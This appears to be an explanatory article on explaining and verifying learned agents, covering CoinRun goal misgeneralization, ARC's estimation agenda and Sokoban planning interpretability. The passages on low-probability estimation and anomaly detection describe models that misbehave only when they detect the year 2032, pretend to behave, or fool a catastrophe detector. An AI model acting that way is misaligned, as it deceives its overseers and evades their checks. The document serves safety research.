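# General and system-specific explanations for verifying learned agents

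## What it means to explain and to verify a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that learned through training how to choose its actions or outputs, such as a program that learns to play a video game from its score or a language model that answers questions. Verifying an agent means establishing how it will behave in situations where nobody has observed it. Explaining it means describing, in words or mathematics, how its internal structure produces its behavior. Engineers can build capable agents without being able to explain or verify them, and researchers disagree about how much explanation verification requires.

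### How training produces a black box

Most learned agents today are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the results, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. In reinforcement learning, which trains most game-playing agents, the examples come from an environment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent observes a state, picks an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, learning to make the total reward as large as possible. The agent's rule for choosing actions based on states is called its policy, and when the policy is a neural network, that rule exists only as weights.

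Each unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. This last step is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A plain stack of layers of such units is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a small network. Suppose two units receive the same number x, one computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two. For x = 3, the units output 3 and 0, and for x = −3, they output 0 and 3. The sum is 3 in both cases, because the network computes the absolute value of x.

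Larger ReLU networks have the same structure. On a given input, each unit is either on or off, and once you know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Across all inputs, the network is a patchwork of these linear pieces. As networks get larger, the reasons for their outputs stop being obvious.

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Sometimes the owner keeps the internals secret, but a person who has all of a network's weights can be in much the same position, because nobody can interpret them. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He can generate random mathematics problems and observe that the language model GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but he cannot work out that success rate from how the model operates, which is to him "a giant black box of incomprehensible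 arithmetic". He concludes that without knowing why a network works, you don't know which change in its inputs will stop it working.

Researchers now disagree about how opaque neural networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that bad tools had made networks look more opaque than they are. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons (units) of the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. These results are preliminary, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the technical paper is still to come. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee of understanding all of it, since a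 neuron that looks harmless may contribute to something harmful when it fires with another. His objection would hold even if the 70% rose to 100%, because knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to know what the neurons do in combination.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which good test results don't establish what goal the agent has learned. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the paper's training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it competently.

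Testing shows that the agent gets the coin on levels of the kind it has seen. The same tests don't show what it will do when the coin is somewhere else, because "go to the coin" and "go right" both succeed on every test level. The agent may get the coin by tracking it or by tracking a cue that had always accompanied it. Knowing which is true would let us predict the agent's behavior in the untested case without running it.

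When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but applies them to the wrong goal. This can be hard to detect from a score alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which might suggest that it was seeking the coin with mediocre skill. But a script that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because an agent moving right often runs into the coin by accident.

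The problem was easy to fix once people knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate work that replicates the result, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Behavioural testing can therefore distinguish the goal from the cue, and training can separate them, provided somebody has already thought of the cue. That is easy in CoinRun, but a system that reads most of the internet may encounter thousands of such cues, which no one has listed.

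### What sampling leaves open

The standard way to test a black box is by sampling, which means running it on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. Sampling requires no understanding of the black box's internals, and it works very well for common behaviours.

Rare failures are hard to measure by running the agent repeatedly. If a failure has probability p on each run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. You need about 1/p runs to expect one failure, and even then you will see none about 37% of the time. Tripling the runs lowers that to about 5%. With far fewer than 1/p runs, the estimate is almost always zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a zero estimate does not distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

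Their own experiment gives a sense of how much computation sampling can take. They took language models of one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, and asked how often each would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) on random inputs. The tokens of interest had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To get true values for comparison, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs, more than four billion, for every type of input they studied. Even in that many runs, a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times. They limited their estimation methods to 2^16 runs, or 65,536, which gives plain sampling roughly one chance in 15,000 of seeing a one-in-a-billion token.

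Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give two reasons to care about very rare failures. In some uses a single failure is unacceptable, and a model that answers enough requests will eventually produce even low-probability events. A model that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each request and answers a billion requests a day will fail about once a day, but a test of a million runs would very probably find no failures.

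More runs also provide evidence only about the distribution of inputs they were sampled from. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs that are rare in training can become much more likely in use, particularly when people search for them, as they do when writing "jailbreaks" to get around a language model's restrictions. In CoinRun, the extreme case, the training levels contained no misplaced coins, so the agent would have looked like a good coin-collector however many samples were drawn from them.

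### How an explanation could serve verification

The strictest kind of verification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system has a stated property on every input in a stated range. A weaker result would be a trustworthy estimate of how often the system fails, including failures too rare to sample. Both cover inputs on which nobody has run the system, so they need support beyond observed runs, which an explanation of the system might provide.

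ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a toy circuit. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and has an upper and a lower half, joined by a final OR gate. It looks random, but it always outputs TRUE. One way to confirm this is to try all 256 possible inputs. Another is to compare the halves gate by gate and notice that the lower half is the exact negation of the upper, with ANDs and ORs swapped and NOT gates placed to complete the negation. The final gate therefore computes "something, or its opposite", which is always true. If the same design had 800 inputs, trying every combination would take 2^800 runs, while comparing the halves would mean checking about 800 pairs of gates.

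Trained networks are rarely so tidy, and ARC does not expect explanations of them to be proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes around three million. That saving depends entirely on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation used for verification has to be right about such links, which is why ARC's heuristic explanations treat parts as unrelated only until someone points out a connection.

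A correct explanation of one part of an agent may also fail to predict what the whole agent does. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with two components, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. An investigator who assumed that these values showed the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

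The word "explanation" is also used more loosely. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning and finds no agreed way to classify these methods. Many of them fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) that imitates the agent's choices. One of these, VIPER, produces trees simple enough to check for properties such as never losing at the video game Pong. This check is useful if you deploy the tree, but it guarantees nothing about the original network wherever the two might disagree, and it doesn't explain how the network makes its choices.

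However, an explanation used for verification does not have to be readable. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and wants an algorithm to read it and return the estimate. Such an explanation might be enough for verification, even if it would explain almost nothing to a researcher who hopes to understand the system personally.

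### Three things called brute force

Brute-force search means trying every candidate. Whether it can scale depends on what the candidates are, and people use the phrase for at least three different searches.

If the candidates are inputs, trying them all is feasible for the eight-input circuit but for very little else. There are 2^98,304 possible colour images of just 64 by 64 pixels, and if the inputs are real numbers, there is no finite list to try.

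The cases to check may be internal to the network. A ReLU network with n units has at most 2^n patterns of on and off units, and within each pattern it is linear, so a single calculation can settle infinitely many inputs. That makes an exhaustive check possible in principle even for continuous inputs. Checking every pattern is infeasible in the worst case, since 100 units can give about 10^30 patterns, but many patterns may never occur. A single layer of 100 units that reads two numbers divides the input plane into at most 5,051 regions, whereas with 100 inputs all 2^100 patterns can occur. Programs called solvers can rule out whole groups of cases together, but how much of this growth they can handle is as much a practical question as a theoretical one.

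The candidates may also be explanations, in which case one searches through possible descriptions of a network's structure for one that accounts for its behaviour. This requires some way of scoring the descriptions. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the idea that if an explanation has no more parameters than the network, an exhaustive search for the explanation takes no longer than an exhaustive search for the network. In practice, training finds networks through small improvements instead of exhaustive search, and ARC hopes that a search for explanations can do the same alongside it. ARC acknowledges that explanations will not always be smaller than the models they explain, so the comparison gives some reason for hope but does not establish that the search is feasible.

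These searches can succeed or fail independently. Trying every input is impossible, but that doesn't rule out searching through a network's internal cases. A solver that checks every internal case of a network with a few hundred units proves something about that network, but it doesn't show that anyone can find an explanation of a language model.

### Two questions and four positions

There are four positions on two questions about verifying learned agents. The first question is whether verification calls for one general, automatic method of explanation or a separate explanation of each system. The second is whether brute-force search, in any sense of the term, can scale to large networks.

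ARC is betting on a general method that finds explanations automatically, whether or not a human could follow them. Its stated goal in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* is to outperform sampling for any trained neural network. Others think networks differ too much for a general method, so researchers have to work out each explanation by studying the particular system and its task. Advocates of exhaustive checking and proof would use solvers to establish the required property directly in each case, with or without an account of why it holds. Some researchers expect general-purpose tools to produce only partial explanations, but think these can still catch enough problems to be useful.

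## The case for one general automatic method

Christiano founded ARC, a non-profit research organisation, after running OpenAI's language model alignment team. ARC does theoretical research on producing formal explanations of how neural networks behave, and it wants a method that applies to any network without a researcher having to work out each one. The details of its plan have changed a lot since 2022, but it still starts from the idea that if people can define an explanation mathematically, a computer can look for one.

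### Explanation as a search problem

In late 2022 ARC planned to define "explanation" formally, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and check whether a given instance of a behaviour arose in the way its explanation describes. Christiano thought finding the explanations was the step most likely to fail, but he argued in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that it was worth attempting.

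If researchers had a formal definition of explanation and a verifier (a program that checks whether a candidate meets the definition), finding an explanation would be a well-posed search problem with an objective that a computer can easily calculate. Training already works this way. Nobody can write a language model's weights by hand, but engineers can score a set of weights, and gradient descent finds good ones through repeated small adjustments. Without a definition, a person has to judge every proposed explanation, so the number of networks anyone can explain depends on how many people are free to judge.

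The definition need not require that a person can follow the explanation. Researchers who study networks by hand often want explanations that are small or readable, and Christiano thinks these are likely to be significantly harder to find than any explanation at all. He gives the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record and often predicts a smiling face. In a simplified version, one neuron in the model represents "there is a person in front of the camera". An investigator could confirm this by checking that the neuron fires when a person is likely to be there, and that faces appear on camera when it fires. She could then tell whether the model predicts a face because a person is present or because somebody has tampered with the camera.

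Christiano doesn't expect a real model to contain such a neuron. The same information might be in a complicated function of many activations, which no one could understand at a glance. But verification only requires telling the two cases apart, and a program could use the function to do that.

Christiano raises the worry that this plan moves the whole difficulty of alignment into the step called "finding explanations", as in a shell game. He answers that alignment research has often struggled even to define what it wants, so arriving at a well-defined search problem is progress even if the search turns out to be intractable. That is a fair defence of the research, but an intractable search would still leave the agent unverified. He also expects that whatever blocks ARC's search would probably block mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and activations carry out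 its computation. If he is right, explaining networks by hand, without the formalism, would not avoid the problem.

### Presuming that parts are unrelated

Mathematical proof is already a formal kind of explanation that a program can check, but ARC thinks it is too strict for large networks. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst about it because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. These worst-case assumptions weaken the final guarantee.

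For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but almost everyone expects it because no one knows of a pattern that favours or disfavours zero. The best guess therefore comes from treating the digits as uniformly random, which gives 1/10. ARC's heuristic explanations likewise assume a lack of structure until somebody points some out, so they are always open to revision. If a mathematician discovered that zeros become rarer after the trillionth digit, the estimate would have to change, whereas no later discovery can overturn a correct proof.

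The default assumption is called the presumption of independence, and a 2022 ARC paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tries to make it mathematically precise. Consider the formula (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), where each input is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If we presume that the brackets are independent, the whole formula is true 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But both brackets contain x2, so the formula is true exactly when all three inputs are true, which happens 1/8 of the time, twice the first estimate. Once someone points out the shared input, the same style of reasoning gives the right answer.

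People who study networks by hand already reason like this. In one image-recognition network, an early neuron that responds to curves feeds a later one that also does, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. Researchers conclude from these weights that the later neuron detects curves because of the earlier one. To prove anything about the later neuron from this connection, they would also have to show that no third neuron, which ARC calls an "anti-early curve detector", cancels the signal. Instead, they assume there isn't one unless someone finds it, and other researchers accept this as reasonable. ARC wants to make this reasoning precise enough for an algorithm to follow.

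A heuristic explanation has no guarantee, so how far to trust it depends on how hard people have looked for structure that would change it. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly enough. The need for such a thorough search is one of the better reasons to automate it, because a person can look for a cancelling neuron in one small circuit but not for every such link in a network with a trillion weights.

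### Three conditions at one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies this reasoning to a model M and a catastrophe detector C, a second program that takes M's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers might build a detector by having a group of GPT-5 instances investigate each output for anything suspicious. If the inputs x come from a distribution D, the average of C(M(x)) is the probability of catastrophe.

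The earlier example of a catastrophe that needs three rare conditions depends on two separate discoveries about structure. The first comes from looking inside C and noticing that it returns 1 exactly when three simpler tests, P1, P2 and P3, all return 1. The second comes from looking at M and D and finding that the three tests are independent of one another on inputs from D. Together they justify multiplying:

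E[C(M(x))] = E[P1(M(x))] × E[P2(M(x))] × E[P3(M(x))] = 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Here E means the average over inputs from D. We then need sampling only to measure the three factors, so about three million runs can replace about 10^18.

Both totals are only large enough to expect a single hit, so neither would give a precise answer. Ten million runs for each condition would nearly always produce several hits, and the resulting total of 30 million is still less than one 30-billionth of 10^18. An algorithm that could also explain why each condition was rare might need even fewer runs. ARC acknowledges that the example is simplistic and that trained networks will have far more sophisticated structure than three independent tests.

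### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025 ARC had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. It then adopted sampling as the benchmark, in a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Its symbols are these:

- M is now an architecture, the layout of a network before anyone fills in the weights, and θ is the weights. M_θ is the resulting network, with the catastrophe detector attached, so that it takes in bits and returns a number.
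- x is a random string of input bits, and c, the context, is a second random string that the network also receives.
- π is the advice, an explanation of the network's structure. It has nothing to do with the number π.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time for it.
- G_M is the estimator, the algorithm that takes in θ, π, c and ε and returns an estimate of the network's average output over x.

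The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, such that for every θ there is advice π of length at most O(|θ|), such that for every ε greater than zero:

1. G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
2. E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", and |θ| is the length of θ. E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x. Var_x, the variance, measures how much the output varies with x.

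The first two conditions require the estimator to do at least as well as random sampling. If you average N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. With N = 1/ε², that error is ε² times the variance, which is the bound in condition 2, and the runs take 1/ε² times as long as one run, which is the limit in condition 1. For ε = 0.01, this allows enough time for 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is about 0.005.

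ARC's first version of the principle did not include the context c, so the advice could simply state the network's average output and the estimator could print it. This would be fast and perfectly accurate, but it would not help anyone understand the network. Adding c prevents this, because the advice must be fixed before the context is drawn, and each context can have a different average. A 100-bit context allows about 10^30 different averages, far too many to list in advice that is about as long as the network, but a description of the structure that produces them might still fit.

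The estimator only has to be accurate on average over c. ARC can't ask for accuracy on every c, because c might encode a very hard computation, and advice that doesn't depend on c couldn't help the estimator with it.

### A condition without a definition

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and the principle depends heavily on the word. Without condition 3, plain sampling would satisfy the principle with no advice, because the other two conditions only describe what sampling does. ARC admits that its statement is not fully formal without a definition. It says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the statement to guide their work, but an outsider would have to share those opinions to test the conjecture.

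Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, while sampling infers it from examples. Suppose the advice gives an estimate of 0 for the average output and nothing else useful. The estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because it has confirmed 100 inputs and has no structural evidence that the others also give 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until someone supplies it. With poor advice, a mechanistic estimate can therefore be far worse than a sampled one.

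*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) offers a working rule that a mechanistic estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers the components of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons fire together on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they fire together in general. It can still choose at random what to examine. To estimate whether numbers below 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, one could score each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and check 1,000 numbers at random. If the scores add up to 40, a sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that presumes the unchecked scores are unrelated and average zero divides by 2^30 instead, and estimates about 0.00000004.

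Such caution makes more sense for a trained network than for a list of whole numbers, where it seems unreasonable. Training has pushed the network towards looking good on the inputs people check, so good behaviour on those inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on others.

### Why an estimator might keep up with sampling

Sampling works on any network, whatever its structure, so it isn't obvious that deduction could always do as well. ARC's intuition is that any gap between the estimate and the truth that is too large to be chance must have a structural cause, and that good advice would point to it.

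For a circuit with 100 input bits, a simple heuristic argument might give an average output of 0.5 when the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The difference could arise because different gates share inputs, as in the formula with the repeated x2, and advice can include that fact without anyone running the circuit. Alternatively, only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 possible settings, for no deeper reason. In that case, the advice only needs to include the fact that the last 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can find the 49% by trying all 1,024 settings.

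The same example shows why ARC claims only to match sampling in the general case. If the estimator has time for 512 runs, it can check half the settings and guess 50/50 for the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which isn't a dramatic improvement. With 1,024 runs it gets the exact answer, while sampling still doesn't. ARC expects trained networks to have a great deal of structure, so it hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will easily beat it on trained ones. The principle itself doesn't imply this.

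The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check that its advice is true. ARC considered a version that did, and concluded that the estimator would need |θ| times as much time, which for a network with a trillion parameters means roughly a trillion times more computation. ARC prefers to rely on the process that produced the advice. This is in slight tension with the 2022 argument, in which a verifier made the search well-posed. A search for advice still needs some way to score candidates, and ARC has informally proposed surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence.

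### One estimator for every program

As stated, the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, such as one for MLPs and another for language models. ARC's appendix on universal Turing machines removes this freedom by using a universal Turing machine, U, in place of the architecture. A Turing machine is an idealised computer program, and a universal one can run any other from its description. θ is then a program instead of a set of weights, and U_θ(c, x) is the result of running that program on c and x. ARC stops every program after a million steps so that running time doesn't complicate the argument. The principle then becomes the claim that a single estimator G can handle every such program, provided it gets advice suited to the program.

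A solution to this case would solve the others, because any network M_θ is also a program, made up of the weights θ and a fixed amount of code for using them. Anyone who wants an estimator for M can translate the network into that program and pass it to G along with the advice. The same algorithm would therefore work for game-playing agents, language models and sorting routines, and only the advice would change.

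ARC also describes a version without advice, in which the program is the random context. The estimator G(c, ε) would have to get closer to the right average as it was given more time, and eventually do so for every program, however complex. ARC calls this "an interesting and arguably bold statement" and thinks such an estimator would probably have to search systematically for structure on its own.

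ARC expects each network to need its own explanation, π. The estimator is the same for every network, and ARC hopes the procedure for finding π will be too. The principle asserts only that suitable advice exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", adds that an algorithm can build the advice while the network trains. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano judges these two claims separately. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete.

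### Where the explaining stops

The principle uses uniformly random bits as inputs, which real agents don't receive. Part of this gap is easy to close. A generative model can turn random bits into inputs such as pictures of animals, and the estimator can then treat the generator and the network as one computation. But someone has to train the generator on data, because deduction alone can't establish facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help.

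A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 thought this was a serious obstacle, and left very sceptical of the whole plan. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, his account of the problems, some facts have no explanation inside the network, such as the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", so the explanation has to take them as given. But then it is unclear what stops it from also taking as given that "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to". An explanation that did so could miss that a model was only pretending to behave.

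An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC used to think that some facts about pure computation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, might also count as brute regularities. It now wants to explain everything inside a purely computational system. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, the estimator should derive that figure more accurately than playing out games would. Only facts about outside data can go unexplained, and simpler ones are preferable. A method that favours simple facts about the data could adopt "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters, but would not adopt "the model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

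This answer is cleaner and more ambitious than the one ARC had in 2025, because it commits ARC to explaining every computational regularity. The reply also describes a single π of about a trillion parameters that would work for typical questions about a trillion-parameter network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state would need roughly n more bits of advice. For a network with random weights, π can be empty, and estimators have made the most progress on this case, as in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

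### Training against failures nobody has seen

ARC wants these estimates mainly for training. Developers would search for a distribution D that makes catastrophe as likely as possible, while adjusting M to make catastrophe on D as unlikely as possible. Adversarial training like this already exists, but when it relies on sampling, failures must be common enough to appear in the samples. A mechanistic estimate could be above zero before anyone had seen a failure, so training could work to reduce that estimate.

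*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester without access to the internals has to write inputs that convincingly come from 2032, and a capable model may notice that the dates on newspaper articles in the input don't fit the rest. With a good estimator, the tester can randomise the details she can't predict, such as the president's name, and need only hope that some combination would be convincing. If three neurons each detect one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three fire, the estimator can assign a probability to all three firing without anyone finding an input that makes them do so. Developers could then select models with a lower probability of misbehaving.

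All of this assumes a detector that recognises catastrophes, but a model more capable than its detector might fool it. ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a familiar result has come about in an unfamiliar way. The method grew out of ARC's first major research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of finding out what a model has worked out when the evidence people can see may be misleading. ARC has since dropped most of its early approaches to ELK but kept this one.

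The standard example, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. The explanation π of those predictions is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture looks the same, but π no longer explains it because the arrangement of atoms has changed. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. The arrangement normally persists because little disturbs it, but here the robber disturbed it greatly and then deliberately restored it.

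When a new input makes a model's output f(x) differ from its average over the training data, the method estimates how much of the difference comes from the mechanisms that cause such differences in training. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, since an ordinary-looking input can trigger an unusual mechanism. To protect the catastrophe detector C, ARC would explain why C usually returns 0 in training and define a second signal, A(x), which is 1 when C returns 0 for some other reason. Developers would then train M to reduce the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that M isn't rewarded for outputs that merely evade the detector.

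ARC suggested several ways for others to test the idea on a small scale. One is to train a backdoor into a network, so that certain inputs make it output a large number, and then see whether a method can recognise such an input from the mechanism it triggers. Another is to have a language model write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer but be writing a character who doesn't, and a good method should distinguish these cases.

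In late 2022, anomaly detection took up about a third of ARC's research. According to ARC's 2026 overview, researchers had mostly set it aside while they worked on why models perform well at all, and nobody had managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. For now, an estimate of how often an agent fails can be no better than the detector that defines failure.

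## The case for explaining each system on its own terms

ARC wants explanations that no person has to find or read. Other researchers study one network closely and describe what it does using the concepts of its task. In their view, two networks may solve the same task differently, so an explanation has to start from the individual network. A person who understands the task can also guess at structure that a general search would have no basis for testing. Researchers can then check the guess by changing the network's internals and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

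Explanations of learned agents vary widely. Saulières drew on 12 earlier surveys for his review of explainable reinforcement learning, and searched for further work using similar terms such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent". The review covers methods designed for reinforcement learning and methods borrowed from research on classifiers, such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced a move, or pick out typical stretches of play.

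This variety is only weak evidence that every system needs its own explanation. Researchers use different methods partly because they ask different questions, and some methods in the review work on any model. Studies of the internal workings of a single network provide better evidence.

### Looking for a plan in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets.

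The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries memory from one step to the next. It uses a design from 2019 called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network updates this memory three times before each move. Nobody built in a model of what a push would do, but the agent solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. This suggests that it plans, although a complicated set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

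Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans in Sokoban might store its plan square by square, because what happens to a square depends only on the squares next to it. They proposed two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

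They tested the guess with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For each square, the probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored there. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent must have computed much of the information.

The researchers drew the readings on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

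To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that it could solve by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short one. For each value of a concept, a probe learns a vector, or list of numbers, and adding that vector to the agent's memory at a square shifts the probe's reading there towards that value. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the agent walk the long path 98.8% of the time and push a box along the long path 80.6% of the time.

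Random vectors of similar size sent the agent on the longer walk 27.8% of the time but succeeded in the box test only 4.1% of the time, so the box result is more persuasive. It also depended on the layer, since the same changes worked only 56.2% of the time in the first layer.

### From the plan to the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a separately trained DRC network of the same size. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that individual channels hold the plan, so they didn't need probes. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They counted 59 such channels, which they called path channels. Some cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the memory can hold two different pushes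 for the same square at different times.

Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but stopping only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

Editing the path channels also controlled the agent better than editing its memory with probes. Edits to the channels that represent the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits made with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

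Because the path channels hold the plan directly, the researchers could look for the planning algorithm in the weights that connect them. They found four steps:

1. Weights that read the board start short pieces of path beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with a preference for straight lines over turns.
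3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes compete at a square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

They checked the third step by making the negative values at a wall positive. The agent's plan then ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels but only 48.9% in the short-range ones. The researchers think negative values in the short-range channels often have other uses.

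The explanation also helped repair a failure. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, counting the outer walls, and it failed a zig-zag level when the grid was larger than 15 by 15. The path channels showed the plan fading as it got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, but larger increases could make its plans chaotic.

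The most interesting result for verification is that, judging by its weights, the agent seems to take whichever route connects first. This is usually the shortest route, because the plan grows one square at a time. Since each move also reduces its reward by 0.1 points, an observer would naturally conclude instead that the agent values short routes.

To distinguish between these two possibilities, the researchers placed two partly built routes in the agent's memory, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the route of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter needed two, it chose the shorter. As in CoinRun, two accounts of the agent's goal fit its ordinary behaviour, but here the researchers found the alternative by reading the network. However, the test started from an artificial memory state, which the agent might never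 reach in normal play.

### What the Sokoban explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. They couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides to work on one box, switch to a second, and then return to the first. Sometimes the agent chooses a different plan after a change that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent one square or slightly altering an obstacle.

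These unresolved details matter more for verifying the agent than for finding out whether it plans, because the explanation can't always predict which plan the agent will choose in a new level. The evidence also consists mainly of success rates on levels the researchers ran, and they derived no limit on how often the agent fails on other levels.

### Two explanations of the same kind of network

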